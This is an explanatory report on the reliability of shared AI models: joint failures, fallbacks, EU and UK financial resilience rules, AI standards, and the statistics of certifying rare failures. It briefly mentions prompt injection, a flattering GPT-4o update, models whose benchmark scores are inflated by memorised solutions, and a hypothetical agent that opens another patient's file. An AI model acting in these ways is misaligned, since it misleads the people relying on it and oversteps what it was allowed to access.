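Knight and Leveson studied only one problem, and their programs had at most 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work, and advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

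Knight and Leveson hypothesized about why several programs shared so many faults. Testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave those that many people make, because common mistakes tend to involve difficult cases that testers also overlook. If AI is similar, a standard that relies on tests would mostly remove faults unique to each model, and the hospitals' risk would stay close to 1%. Knight and Leveson also suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

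Knight and Leveson gave each program different acceptance tests because a common set might have filtered out the common faults. A standard could filter them out on purpose by giving every model the same tests. Every provider would then have to fix failures on the difficult cases in the tests, but the certified models may all still fail on a case the tests leave out.

The experiment is also a reason not to accept poor quality just because there is a fallback. Some supporters had argued that each version could be less reliable because the vote would catch its mistakes, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. In the hospital example, if each model's own faults tripled to 3%, both models would still fail in only about 1.1% of years. But if the shared faults doubled, the risk of both models failing would also double.

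Language models have since made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this approach. If one model writes all the versions, they may contain errors that come from the same misunderstandings, as the students' programs did.

### Rules for when the model fails anyway

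Some rules are meant to keep a service running after a model fails. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that these are separate from rules about whether a model is trustworthy. For example, a bank can be unable to operate without a model even if that model is accurate, fair and well documented.

In his first step, an organisation maps its suppliers by listing every AI component behind each important service, including models hidden inside products it has bought. It then asks what would happen if each one disappeared. Another model might replace it, or the service might continue more slowly with staff or a simpler program. If neither would work, the organisation needs an exit plan for moving to another supplier, and ideally software that lets it change models without rebuilding the product. Exit plans matter most when a provider withdraws a model permanently, because there is no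 repair to wait for.

A fallback has to work when it is needed. Shelby calls a manual process fictional if the organisation has closed it or let staff forget how to do it. If the second model in the hospital example worked only half the time when staff turned to it, perhaps because nobody had updated the connection, the hospitals would lose service in about 1.5% of years instead of 1.01%.

Typists may be a better fallback, because they don't share the model's faults. Suppose a hospital's typists can't cope in one out of ten model failures. The hospital would then lose dictation in 0.2% of years (0.02 × 0.1), a fifth of the risk with the second AI model. A model failure would also leave about ten hospitals without notes instead of 100, as long as typists in different hospitals don't all fail for the same reason. Typing is slower, though, and hospitals have to keep enough trained people to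 do it.

Someone also has to notice that the model has failed, and a monitor that checks only for outages will not catch a gradual loss of quality. Shelby recommends regularly testing the model on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors should trigger the fallback. He admits this is much harder when an organisation rents the model and the provider can change it without notice.

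His framework is a proposal, and he illustrates it with invented firms. But UK and EU laws on operational resilience in finance already contain many of the same elements.

### What the EU and the UK require in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that those contracts must include protections such as service continuity plans, the return of data and the right to terminate. Suppliers that support a critical function may also have to take part in simulated cyberattacks.

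Supervisors can use the registers to see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single bank can see. The three European supervisors collected the registers before they chose which suppliers to oversee directly, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The supervisors considered how important each supplier was to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish List Of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. They designated 19 companies on 18 November 2025.

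The UK has a similar regime for companies it calls critical third parties. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, designates the companies, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* reports that designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and each bank must still manage its own suppliers. Direct oversight may therefore make a supplier less likely to fail, while the banks' fallbacks limit the damage when the supplier fails.

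The evidence so far is modest and doesn't concern AI models specifically. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% started with an outside supplier. Two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption, which suggests firms can often contain them. These are the first annual figures under DORA, so they can't show whether firms have become better at containing failures.

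Designation doesn't prevent every outage. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft, both on the EU list, had outages in autumn 2026 that lasted hours for Google Cloud and a whole day for Microsoft. We can't know how many outages there would have been without supervision. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also suggests that EU regulators may have limited control over cloud providers, even though some of their European subsidiaries are on the list.

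### Has either regime designated an AI company?

By 2 December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects one to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

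The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* reports that the committee called such companies "single points of failure". The committee also accused the authorities of waiting to see what would happen. The Bank of England's deputy governor rejected that description in Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

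The government designated parts of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle in July. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other financial suppliers in November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). One of the new companies, Form3, runs its payment services on several cloud providers at once, so payments continue if one fails. The government expects the list to remain short. After the July designations, the committee said ministers might still need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

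Some AI services may already be indirectly supervised, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform has a contract with a designated cloud company, although Anthropic itself is not designated. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the companies but doesn't specify whether the services regulators will oversee include access to AI models.

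In a statement of 31 July 2026, European supervisors told financial firms how to manage the risks from advanced AI models, but placed no new legal duties on the models' developers. For now, an AI company is more likely to encounter DORA's requirements in a customer's contract than in a supervisor's order. A large bank may be able to insist on an exit clause and a right to audit, but a small hospital probably can't. Both regimes apply only to finance, so no supervisor would use them to count how many hospitals depend on the same model.

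## What do technical standards for AI reliability require?

DORA and the UK regime don't cover hospitals, so hospitals rely heavily on the standards their suppliers choose to follow. Most AI standards cover how a company organises its work. Some describe how to test a system, or which qualities to test for. Very few set a level that a system must reach, and almost none do so for general-purpose models.

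### Procedures, tests and limits

A management standard prescribes an organisation's procedures. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks of its AI systems at planned intervals and whenever it plans a significant change, and must regularly audit its own procedures. Outside firms can certify the organisation, but this doesn't certify any particular model. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. The paper lists Anthropic among the companies that have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, though the interviewees said that few companies follow international AI standards overall.

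The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a European management standard for AI, requires companies to have measurable quality goals but lets them choose those goals. Under the draft, part of which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a company also "shall determine and systematically review the regulatory requirements" that its AI systems must meet. One dictation firm could aim for at most one garbled dose in 1,000 notes and another for at most one in 100,000, and both could follow the standard as long as the law sets no stricter limit.

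The draft also defines quality as meeting legal requirements. According to a note, this excludes customers' expectations, which ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes. For example, if a hospital expects dictation to work every Monday morning, that is part of quality under the draft only if a law requires it.

Standards for testing and quality are more technical. ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that the buyer and seller of an AI system might want to specify. It treats robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs or conditions change, as part of reliability. A hospital could use these terms in a contract, but it would have to negotiate the numerical targets itself.

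The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI models. Its second part covers formal methods, which prove how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs instead of testing individual examples. Engineers can use these methods to check stability, for example, which means that the answer stays the same when the input changes within stated limits.

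Suppose a simple program marks a message as urgent when 3*a* − 2*b* is above zero, where *a* and *b* are two measurements of the message. If each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1, the score can be wrong by up to 0.5 (3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1). This proves that the program will always mark a message that scores 0.6 as urgent, without anyone testing every possible error. A message that scores 0.4 has no such guarantee. Nobody can yet give a proof like this for the hospitals' model, because a language model does this kind of arithmetic with billions of numbers and there is no obvious limit on how differently two doctors can say the same thing.

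A performance standard sets a required level of performance. IEC 61508, the safety standard that engineers use to estimate β, has four such levels. At the lowest, a safety function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. At the highest, the limit is once in 100 million hours. For software, however, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that get stricter at each level rather than requiring a measured failure rate, because nobody can run a program long enough to observe failures that rare.

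No widely used standard sets a comparable limit for general-purpose models, partly because these models have no single task whose failures a standard could count. A limit on garbled doses makes sense for dictation but not for a model that also writes software. Countries can also disagree about the right limit. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said, for example, that a standard based on the US four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in the UK. That rule tests for discrimination by checking whether one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's.

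### Which requirements would make each failure rarer?

Rules for introducing changes would help most with outages. If a standard had required OpenAI to try its June 2025 update on a few servers first, engineers might have stopped the rollout after losing only those servers. A requirement to keep an emergency repair tool ready would probably have shortened the fifteen-hour outage, though it would not have prevented it.

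A standard could also limit outages, but its strictness depends heavily on the period over which it counts failures. Requiring 99.9% of requests to succeed over a year allows failures equal to about 8.8 hours of complete outage. OpenAI's June 2025 outage lasted 15.4 hours, but at most about 25% of API requests failed at any time, so it would have used less than 3.9 of those hours. The company could still have met the yearly limit. If the standard had applied the same 99.9% to each month, it would have allowed only 43 minutes, and OpenAI would probably have exceeded that.

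Monitoring a system while it is in use is the relevant requirement for catching a loss of quality that nobody notices. Shelby recommends regular tests on known cases, for example. These tests have to run on the same servers that handle customers' requests, because Anthropic's bugs of August 2025 were in those servers rather than in the model. A general requirement to run tests would have done little to catch those bugs, since Anthropic was already running tests.

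The draft of EN 18286 has chapters on monitoring and on changes to AI systems, but it is aimed mainly at companies that sell high-risk systems, and the model in such a system can change without the company doing anything. The draft calls a change a "substantial modification" only if the company didn't plan for it in its original assessment and the change affects legal compliance or the system's purpose. A dictation firm may not have to repeat its assessment after a model update if it planned for regular updates, but otherwise it might have to, and it may not find out that the model was updated.

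A standard can require validation to make wrong answers rarer. In the draft, validation means checking a system against requirements that suit its intended purpose. The draft's example is a method for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also use on human serum if it validates the method for serum. Similarly, a dictation firm would have to test its product on recordings from wards and emergency departments that include the drug names doctors use there. This testing catches errors before patients are exposed to them, but only the kinds of errors the testers think of.

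Security requirements make companies look for weaknesses before attackers do. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data or to trick them with specially designed inputs. This should make easy attacks rarer, but it is less likely to stop prompt injection altogether, because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions hidden in a document. Experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that several models could each pass such a security test and still share a weakness.

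Standards protect customers least when a model is withdrawn. They could require a provider to give customers several months' notice, or to keep an old version available while customers switch. But a provider can't give notice of an order like the one against Fable 5. The AI Act can also make withdrawals more common, because a company that finds its high-risk system no longer meets the law must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. That protects patients from a dangerous product, but if all twelve hospitals use the product, they can all lose it.

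None of these requirements would show how many hospitals depend on one model. Draft EN 18286 has a chapter on supply chains, so a software firm that follows it should at least know its own suppliers. But the standard applies to individual companies, and nobody has the job of combining this information across them. In finance, supervisors do that.

### How an EU legal requirement becomes a standard

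The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The product that sorts messages by urgency is the most likely of the hospitals' three to count as high-risk. The dictation and letter-writing products may well fall outside the definition, although a garbled dose can hurt a patient as badly as a wrongly sorted message. The law's requirements for high-risk systems are turned into a technical standard in five steps.

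1. The law sets a general requirement. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it up throughout its life. The seller has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act doesn't say how accurate is accurate enough. Article 15 does mention fallbacks, since a company may make a system robust by adding backups or fail-safe plans.
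2. The Commission requests standards. It made its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The second request covers Articles 10 to 15, Article 17 on quality management and Article 43 on conformity assessment.
3. A committee writes them. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021. Its experts have to agree on a text, which national standards bodies then comment on and vote on. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explains that seven of its officials attend as observers. They can advise on the law, but they have no vote and don't write the text.
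4. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it finds that the standard does what the law requires, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object later, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.
5. Companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirement. A company may also use another standard or its own technical solution, but then it has to show for itself that this meets the law.

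EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to get through all five. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, and the presumption has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption covers only Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, but not those for accuracy and robustness. The standards under Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, matter more for a hospital that wants fewer wrong answers.

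JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, thought the standard did not fully align with the final law. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its chapters to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows the international standard doesn't have to start again.

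### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

JTC 21 was supposed to finish its standards by August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. Smith, who chairs a group that works on AI quality, attributes the delay partly to the size and diversity of the committee. He also points out that the Commission had asked for standards on matters where there was no established practice to write down, which makes agreement harder.

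The EU then postponed the law's deadlines through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. If the hospitals' message sorter is a medical device, its seller has until August 2028 to comply with Article 15.

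According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the postponement was meant to allow time to finish the standards, and systems already in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an old message sorter for years without the seller having to meet Article 15. Mondaq finds it unclear how the new dates affect public authorities, a group that may include many hospitals.

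The Omnibus also adds a duty to cooperate that could help software firms. If a firm changes an AI system so much that it becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, the original company must cooperate with it, including by handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving it some technical access for tests. The firm would otherwise have to discover those weaknesses through its own customers.

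### Why do general-purpose models have a Code of Practice instead?

Article 15 puts the duty on the software firm that sells the message sorter. The provider of the general-purpose model that the sorter runs on has separate duties, which the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC doesn't cover. Until there is a harmonised standard for those duties, the AI Act lets providers use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Omnibus did not postpone the model provider's duties.

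Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in less than a year, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, which is the most useful to a dictation firm choosing a model, providers document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Another chapter covers copyright. The longest, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible *systemic risk*. Their providers must write down how they will identify, test for and limit such risks. They must also protect the models from theft and send the AI Office a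 report on each one.

The Code's list of risks always includes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Outages and ordinary wrong answers are not on it, but providers must also look for other systemic risks that their models pose. The AI Act's preamble gives disruptions of critical sectors as an example, which arguably covers the failure of a model that hundreds of hospitals depend on. The Code sets no limit on how often such a model may be down or wrong.

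Much of the Code resembles a management standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the work, while a model's manager owns its risks. A risk officer might help that manager and monitor the risks, and internal auditors might check whether these arrangements work. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

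Giving someone clear responsibility for the risk, and the authority to delay a release, could prevent some failures. Such a person might have taken the testers' doubts about OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o more seriously. Whether Commitment 8 achieves this depends on how providers interpret it. According to the Commission's analysis, published in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, the allocation of responsibilities is what most needs clarification.

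### What NIST does in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations assign responsibility for risk, identify where and how they use AI, measure the risks, and act on what they find. It treats validity and reliability as the foundation for other qualities of a trustworthy system, and defines reliability much as engineers do. But it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

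NIST has also started writing "zero drafts". It collects suggestions from a wide range of people, writes a preliminary text and gives it to the standards bodies as a starting point. Roberts and Ziosi think this could speed up the work and bring in people who have no time to sit on committees. Some of the civil society representatives they interviewed were sceptical of schemes like this, because commenting on a draft gives them less influence than taking full part in writing it.

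### Who writes the standards?

Critics complain that large technology companies have too much say in the European process for deciding what "appropriate" accuracy means. Only 9% of JTC 21's members came from civil society, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying (Euronews, 2025). Money and time partly explain this. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some people spend 80 hours a week on standards with generous pay from big technology companies, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process.

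The same interviews suggest, however, that OpenAI and several other developers of general-purpose models were largely absent from international standards work, because they had no tradition of participating and their products work well without common standards. A committee can therefore be full of industry experts and still know little about how the models that hospitals share perform in use. Hospitals have a different interest from either group, and if nobody speaks for them, the committee is less likely to discuss whether a supplier should offer a fallback.

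ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But outsiders can't easily check how much influence anyone had. In August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing which organisations the JTC 21 experts work for, and that it didn't directly receive meeting agendas or minutes.

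In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for the content that CEN and CENELEC produce "or the way in which they produce it". The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. She pointed to a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which requires the Commission to monitor in detail how harmonised standards are written. The group argued that these standards are part of EU law, so the public has a right to know who writes them. The Commission replied that it accepted the duty to monitor, but that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies, which are private organisations.

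By April 2026 Anjinho (2026) wanted to know whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more openness from them. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, but if it did, hospitals and their patients would have a better chance of finding out whose idea of "appropriate" ends up in the standard on accuracy.

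### Is it too early to standardise?

An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, and a provider may update its model many times in that time. Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, conclude that traditional standards bodies should not try to "standardise the frontier". These bodies work by consensus, which is hard to reach while researchers still disagree about how to test a model. Some interviewees also warned that a certificate for a particular language model could lose its value soon after an assessor issues it, and thought it might be better to certify the organisation.

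Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that standards bodies write general rules on established problems, such as a requirement to test a model for errors before release. Faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and industry groups, would write detailed specifications of which tests to run, and could replace them when they go out of date. Roberts and Ziosi admit that links between standards bodies and the safety institutes appear weak so far. A general rule could also end up requiring almost nothing if industry-run groups write the detailed tests that decide whether a model passes.

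Supporters of early standards argue that companies need to know what the law requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a clearer route to showing compliance, and says that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice. A small software firm, for example, may hesitate to sell a message sorter to hospitals if it can't tell what "appropriate" robustness means. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) also describes technical standards as crucial to putting the AI Act into practice. These supporters have a stake in the matter, since CEN-CENELEC produces standards and Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems. But the EU delayed legal protections by a year or more when the standards weren't ready, which supports their argument.

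One possible compromise is to write standards faster. ISO and the IEC let outside organisations submit a finished specification for approval, though Roberts and Ziosi worry that less scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their way. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could publish an AI standard without a separate final vote if the earlier vote on the draft was positive. Wider participation tends to slow the work, and some interviewees complained that new members reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. Anjinho's request could therefore conflict with the pressure on JTC 21 to finish before December 2027. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith had already observed this conflict in earlier disputes over participation and working methods.

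Roberts and Ziosi's case study was about fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as methods. They don't claim it represents every problem in AI, and reliability is partly different. Engineers have measured outages, tested changes on a few servers first and practised switching to a backup for decades, so standards bodies could write requirements for these practices without waiting for AI research to settle. Tests for made-up facts or hidden instructions are much less mature and fit better into specifications that someone can revise every few months. A standard on outages and fallbacks would address the most obvious way the twelve hospitals could lose all their tools on the same morning.

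## Can a general-purpose model's reliability be measured well enough to certify?

A limit of one garbled dose in 10,000 notes would protect the twelve hospitals only if an assessor could tell whether their dictation product met it. The obvious test is to dictate many notes, compare each one with its recording and count the errors. A long run without errors limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

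If a product fails on a share *p* of notes, and the failures are independent, the chance of *n* notes in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. After *n* notes without a failure, statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Under this "rule of three", 3,000 notes without a failure support a claim that the rate is under 0.1%, and 3 million support a claim that it is under one in a million.

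Showing that a product meets the hospitals' limit would take 30,000 notes with no garbled doses. A ward that dictates 500 notes a week would need 60 weeks to produce them, and someone would have to check every one. If one note is garbled, the assessor needs about 47,000 notes in total to support the same claim. Even a product ten times better than the limit, which garbles a dose in one of every 100,000 notes, has a 26% chance of at least one error in the 30,000 and so of failing the test.

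Public test sets are often too small to show that a model rarely fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to see whether a model will give harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.14%. On a set of 313 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would get a perfect result 73% of the time. Laboratories could publish the upper limit on the failure rate next to the score at no extra cost, because they already have the numbers needed to calculate it.

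Much larger tests are possible when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests with a million evaluations on school maths problems generated from templates. On one template, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss. A dictation firm could run a similar test by having people read scripted notes aloud and using a computer to compare the transcribed doses with the script. But scripted speech in a quiet room is a poor test of how well the system would work on a ward round at night.

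Testing alone is an impractical way to show that failures are extremely rare. Supporting a claim that a program meets the strictest limit in IEC 61508, one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical models of how software improves during testing don't avoid this problem. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

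Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and he worries that companies that merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

By the same arithmetic, an assessor can't measure the risk of joint failure directly. In the earlier example with 100 hospitals, a standard cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1% a year. To support a claim of "under 1% a year" from experience alone, an assessor would need 300 years without such a failure, or 30 years without one across ten equally reliable models. Assessors have to work from smaller, more frequent failures instead, which may have different causes.

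### What the rule of three assumes

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the tasks the product will be used for, that the product stays the same, and that the assessor can recognise a failure. All of these assumptions are hard to satisfy with general-purpose models.

Dictating 3,000 different notes gives a better estimate of the failure rate than dictating 300 notes ten times each, because the repeats contain the same drug names and voices. Repeats are still useful, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) measured how often models answered unsafely when given each prompt 100 times, at several settings of the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at a temperature of zero, about 5.5% of the answers were unsafe.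 If a prompt fails one time in 20, a single run misses the problem 95% of the time, and ten runs still miss it 60% of the time.

The mix of inputs matters just as much, so a model has no single failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) ties reliability to an *operational profile*, the mix of tasks the model will receive in use. Suppose the dictation product garbles 0.01% of routine notes and 1% of notes with unusual drug names. In a hospital where one note in 100 has an unusual drug name, the overall rate is about 0.02%. On a cancer ward where half the notes have one, it is about 0.5%, or 25 times as high.

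Even a perfect test result therefore applies only to inputs like those tested. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain descriptions into a notation engineers use for system designs, and corrected their output until it passed a check. All 604 cases eventually passed. The researchers conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for the mixture of prompts and models they tested, but they don't extend this to other prompts.

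When a provider updates its model, the earlier trials are evidence only about the old version. If updates come every three months, a ward collects only 6,500 notes with each version, which at best supports a claim that the failure rate is under one in 2,200. The failure rate can also change without an update, as it did when Anthropic's server bugs made Claude's answers worse in August 2025.

Failure is harder to define for AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. It might book the correct scan for a patient after opening another patient's file. Agents may also encounter websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed mix of tasks for calculating a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues therefore think the classical definition of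 reliability can't yet be applied to agents, and offer measures of behaviour to use in the meantime.

### Why average accuracy misleads

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 90% of such jobs without an error, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right. Real agents sometimes notice their mistakes, and if this one corrected half of them, it would complete about 61% of the jobs correctly.

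Average success rates also don't show whether the same tasks fail every time. Researchers check this with *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k*, the share that it solves in all *k*. Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of outcome consistency. They calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

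The table compares two invented agents that both have an average accuracy of 80%.

| Measure | Solves the same 80% of tasks every time | Has an 80% chance on every task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A developer who can try several times and pick the best answer may prefer the second agent. A hospital will usually prefer the first, because it can learn which tasks that agent fails and give those to staff.

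However, consistency has a drawback when many hospitals share a model. If the model always garbles one drug name, all twelve hospitals get that drug wrong every time, whereas occasional errors across all drug names would be scattered across hospitals and days. The consistent fault is easier to find and fix, but until someone finds it, it is much closer to a joint failure.

### Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

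Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires an assistant to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 of the airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were. They combined the results into an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability, but reported safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster.

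Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. In a hospital, such an agent might follow a request to "stop the tablets" but fail when asked to "discontinue the medication".

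Recent models broke the task's rules less often, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. A hospital would need that ability to send only the doubtful notes to a typist.

The small gain in the overall score depends partly on what the score measures. A third of the consistency score, for example, measures whether the agent's costs stay the same from run to run, which matters less to a patient than getting the right dose. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would also score about 0.2 for outcome consistency on average, although its true value is 0. Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup per test, so a better setup might give different results.

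Unless they are always right, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One objection to the whole approach is that capable models will become reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models haven't reached on realistic tasks.

### When the test is wrong

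An assessor also has to trust the answer key. If 1% of the answers in a test are wrong, nobody can use it to show that a model is right 99.9% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the corrected set, the agents were much more accurate and looked less overconfident.

OpenAI found similar problems in two popular programming benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real software problems that experts had already screened for flaws. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the full set. Some tests, for instance, required a specific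 function name that the instructions never mentioned.

The test marked some correct answers as wrong, but it also raised some models' scores by rewarding memorized solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

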